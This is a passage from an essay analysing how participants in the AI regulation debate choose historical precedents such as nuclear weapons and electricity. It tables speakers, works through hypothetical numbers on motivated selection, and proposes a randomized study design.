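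| Sceptic of catastrophe | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Electricity | Permissive | Resilience, without drastic intervention |
| Safety advocate | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Human cloning, inherited gene editing | Cautionary | Six-month pause |
| Safety advocate | Hendrycks, 2023 | COVID-19, nuclear cooperation | Cautionary | Global action on extinction risk |
| Safety advocate | Bengio, 2023 | Control of nuclear weapons | Institutional model | A pause and an international agreement |
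| Safety advocate | Tegmark, 2025 | Calculations before Trinity | Cautionary | Companies calculate the risk |
| Safety advocate | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Space probes, reactors | Cautionary | International halt to superintelligence |
| Safety advocate | Zhao, 2026 | Trinity | Cautionary | International tools to pace development |
| Safety advocate | Weidinger, 2026 | Electricity | Cautionary | The same |
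| Official | Blumenthal, 2023 | Social media | Cautionary | Testing, liability and later licences |
| Official | Graham, 2023 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Institutional model | A licensing agency |
| Official | Guterres, 2023 | International Atomic Energy Agency | Institutional model | A UN agency |
| Official | Vance, 2025 | Steam engine | Permissive | Less safety regulation |
| Official | Cruz, 2025 | The 1990s internet | Permissive | Light rules |
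| Official | California working group, 2025 | Tobacco, fossil fuels | Cautionary | Transparency and incident reports |
| Official | Trump, 2026 | Industrial Revolution, the internet | Permissive | Encourage AI |

People who cite a precedent to argue for permissiveness want few new rules, and those who cite one as a warning want more. That is nearly true by definition, because how speakers use a precedent largely depends on the policy they are defending. Their choice of technology is more informative. People who want stricter rules mostly cite technologies that killed many people or could have, while those who want fewer rules mostly cite technologies that made countries rich.

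The precedents people cite correspond more closely to the policies they favour than to their jobs. Developers disagree with one another, as do officials, and in each group those who want stricter rules make nuclear comparisons more often. But every group in the table except the sceptics of catastrophe cites nuclear technology, and both sides of the argument cite electricity.

The table can't show how common any of this is, since the speakers aren't a random sample. Like Hatz's review, it also leaves out everyone who considered a precedent and dropped it.

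### How sincere speakers could produce the same pattern

An invented example shows why such a pattern is weak evidence of motive. Suppose 80 of 100 safety advocates think an AI catastrophe is likely, while 20 of 100 developers do, and everyone in both groups picks the comparison that seems most accurate to them. Nuclear weapons are the choice of 75 percent of the people who think a catastrophe is likely and 15 percent of the rest.

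| | 100 advocates | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Think catastrophe likely | 80 | 20 |
| Of these, cite nuclear weapons (75%) | 60 | 15 |
| Don't think it likely | 20 | 80 |
| Of these, cite nuclear weapons (15%) | 3 | 12 |
| Total who cite nuclear weapons | 63 | 27 |

Advocates cite the atomic bomb more than twice as often as developers do. This difference comes entirely from what the two groups believe, and nobody has chosen a precedent for its convenience.

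Now suppose that developers who think a catastrophe is likely often avoid mentioning the bomb because it would be bad for business, so that only 45 percent of them cite it. The number of them who cite it falls from 15 to 9, and the total for all developers falls from 27 to 21. An outsider would probably miss such a small change in the total. But among people who think a catastrophe is likely, there is now a large gap between the 75 percent of advocates and the 45 percent of developers who cite the bomb. To detect motivated selection, researchers should therefore compare people who hold the same beliefs but have different interests.

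Makrehchi's paper on three ways of seeing AI shows how one belief can lead to both a precedent and a policy. In discussing risk, he starts from the idea that some AI failures could be catastrophic and irreversible. He compares AI to nuclear technology for this reason, and the same idea supports the audits, tracking of computing power and export controls he recommends. He then notes a major difference, that AI spreads much faster than nuclear technology, and concludes that regulators will have to move faster too. Someone who had picked the comparison only for its effect would have less reason to mention this difference. But Makrehchi may not have formed these ideas in the order the paper presents them.

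One objection is that the belief itself may be motivated. A developer who thought a catastrophe was likely would have to consider resigning, and so has a motive to judge the arguments for one harshly. Suppose that 40 of the 100 developers would think a catastrophe likely if their careers didn't depend on the answer, but 20 of them have persuaded themselves otherwise. Without that pressure, 39 developers would cite nuclear weapons (30 of the 40 who would be worried and 9 of the other 60), rather than the 27 who do.

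Motivated reasoning has led to 12 fewer nuclear comparisons, even though every developer chooses precedents honestly given their beliefs. A researcher who compared people with the same beliefs would find the same rate, 75 percent, on both sides and might wrongly conclude that interests played no part. Bengio describes this kind of motive in his account of his own earlier attitude to the danger. It can affect advocates too, since someone who has spent years raising money to prevent a catastrophe would find it awkward to decide that none is coming.

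But beliefs may also shape careers. People who fear AI may join campaign groups, and people who don't may join AI companies, so the two groups would disagree even if nobody's job changed their mind. Surveying students about AI before they take jobs, and again several years later, could help separate the two effects.

The first explanation, that precedents produce conclusions, could also account for these numbers. Some of the 80 advocates may have come to expect a catastrophe because they had read about nuclear near misses. The example shows that a difference of 63 to 27 is possible without motivated selection, but it gives no reason to think that motivated selection is rare.

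### Audience, expertise and familiarity

Altman's choice of precedent seems to depend a lot on his audience. He cited the internet to Ted Cruz and an atomic agency to foreign governments. Amodei's comparisons depended more on his subject. Adapting to an audience can be manipulative, but it need not be, as when teachers choose examples that a class will know.

An audience or interviewer can also force a speaker to address a precedent. Cameron spent much of his opening speech explaining why Syria wasn't Iraq because he knew MPs were thinking about Iraq. Patel was the one who raised nuclear weapons and enriched uranium in his interview with Huang. Counting mentions alone would turn up many nuclear comparisons in that interview, so a researcher also needs to record who raised each precedent and whether the speaker accepted it.

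Expertise also affects the choice of precedent. George Ball, the official who argued most persistently against escalation in Vietnam, had worked as a lawyer for the French and compared the war with their defeat there in 1954. David and Prémont cite research suggesting that officials tend to use analogies that fit their organisation's usual procedures or its interests. In the AI debate, the physicist Max Tegmark cites the calculations before the Trinity nuclear test, and economists often cite electricity. They may know those cases best. But expertise can't explain everyone's choice, because Andreessen made his name with a web browser and relies heavily on nuclear power as a precedent.

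Familiarity is the most mundane explanation. The historian Ernest May argued that policymakers often use the first comparison that comes to mind without checking whether it fits. Robert Jervis proposed that a case may come to mind because the speaker lived through it, because it marked their generation, or because it was the last war. Mumford lists the same reasons and adds that some events, such as Munich, are notorious enough for every generation to know them.

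*Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war* used the 1991 debate over the Gulf War to test whether people favor precedents from their youth, since the Second World War and Vietnam had shaped different generations. Age doesn't explain much in the AI debate. Geoffrey Hinton, born in 1947, and Sam Altman, who was born in 1985 and is too young to remember much of the Cold War, have both used nuclear comparisons.

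Familiarity probably explains why both sides keep citing the atomic bomb and electricity, while hardly anybody mentions steamboat boiler explosions, which may be a better guide to safety regulation. It can't explain why one side prefers electricity and the other the bomb, because everyone in the debate has heard of both. Blair and colleagues found only mixed evidence that familiar analogies are more persuasive than obscure ones.

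### A study that could separate the explanations

Economists have found people choosing comparisons that suit their interests in a dispute over teachers' pay. Unions and school boards both cite salaries in comparable districts when they negotiate. For *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (1996), Linda Babcock, Xianghong Wang and George Loewenstein asked union and school board presidents in Pennsylvania which districts were comparable to their own. Teachers in the districts that the union presidents named earned about $700 a year more, on average, than those in the districts that the board presidents named.

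These people knew the local schools well, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But a shared cause is possible, because someone who already thinks teachers are underpaid is more likely to become a union leader.

An experiment that Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues published a year earlier avoids this problem by assigning people a side at random. Pairs of participants read the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and then tried to settle. Those who learned their side before reading the file disagreed far more about the award than those who learned it afterwards, and failed to settle 28 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent. Knowing their side had changed how they read the evidence, despite the bonus. Together, the two studies suggest an experiment on the AI risk debate in which people are assigned a side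 at random and then choose their comparisons.

Recent studies of AI address parts of this question. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, in 2021 and 2023, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found three main debates: how developers make AI, whether it is a tool or something more like a mind, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. If people's views on whether AI is a tool or more like a mind predicted their views on its pace, this would support the shared-cause explanation. But Anthis and colleagues aimed to build a theory rather than test one, and the ways of thinking they traced are much broader than historical precedents, as are the narratives in Leach's study of the Senate hearings.

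*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the public's own metaphors for AI on a large scale to learn about attitudes that people find hard to put into words. This method wouldn't show whether beliefs explain people's comparisons, because it uses the comparisons as evidence of the beliefs. The seven-country survey links belief about risk to support for regulation, but doesn't cover precedents. Nobody seems yet to have separately measured the same people's beliefs, choice of precedents and policy preferences.

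A better study would start with a fixed set of texts, so that researchers couldn't pick their favourite quotations. The public comments on the White House's AI Action Plan would suit this well. In early 2025 the government asked what the plan should contain and received more than 10,000 replies, including some from AI companies, investors and safety groups. They all answered the same question from the government at about the same time, which removes much of the variation that comes from writing for different audiences.

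One team of coders would then read each passage that cites a precedent, with the writer's name, employer and policy requests removed. They would record the technology, the episode, the lesson, and whether the writer mentions an episode that an opponent would cite. A second team would code the policy requests. At the end, the first team would guess which side each writer was on. If they were right much more than half the time, the coding wasn't blind, because they could tell a writer's side from the passage.

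The researchers would also need evidence of the writers' beliefs from a source other than the same texts. They could ask each writer in confidence how probable a catastrophe is, and whether AI systems can pursue goals of their own or cause irreversible harm. Asking only whether a catastrophe is likely wouldn't be enough. Suppose the advocates who say yes put the probability at 60 percent on average, and the developers who say yes put it at 30 percent. The two groups might cite different precedents for that reason alone, and the difference would look like motivated selection. Many writers would refuse to answer, and those with the most to hide might refuse most often.

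In the next part of the experiment, other participants would first state their beliefs about AI. The researchers would then randomly assign them to argue for stricter or lighter rules. Everyone would receive the same pack on ten precedents, including some that help each side, and choose three to use. Afterwards, they would privately rate how well each precedent fits AI, with a bonus for matching the ratings of a panel that had no side to defend. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in how often the two sides choose a precedent, the researchers would need about 390 people on each side, assuming roughly half choose that precedent.

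If the people arguing for lighter rules chose electricity more often, this would show only that they can make a case. It would be much more informative if they also privately rated electricity as a better match than the other group did. Random assignment would give the two groups the same starting beliefs on average, so a shared cause couldn't explain the difference. Half of the participants could learn their side only after reading the pack, as in the lawsuit experiment, to show whether bias enters while people read or when they choose.

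The researchers would give a third group no side and have them read about a single precedent, also chosen at random. If people who read about AI's equivalent of the Korean War, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, then gave a higher probability of catastrophe and asked for stricter rules, the precedent would have helped to produce the conclusion. The experiment could find that precedents both produce conclusions and justify them. Its results would apply less to people like Huang and Amodei, who have thought about AI for years and have much more at stake than participants who spend half an hour on the task for a small bonus.
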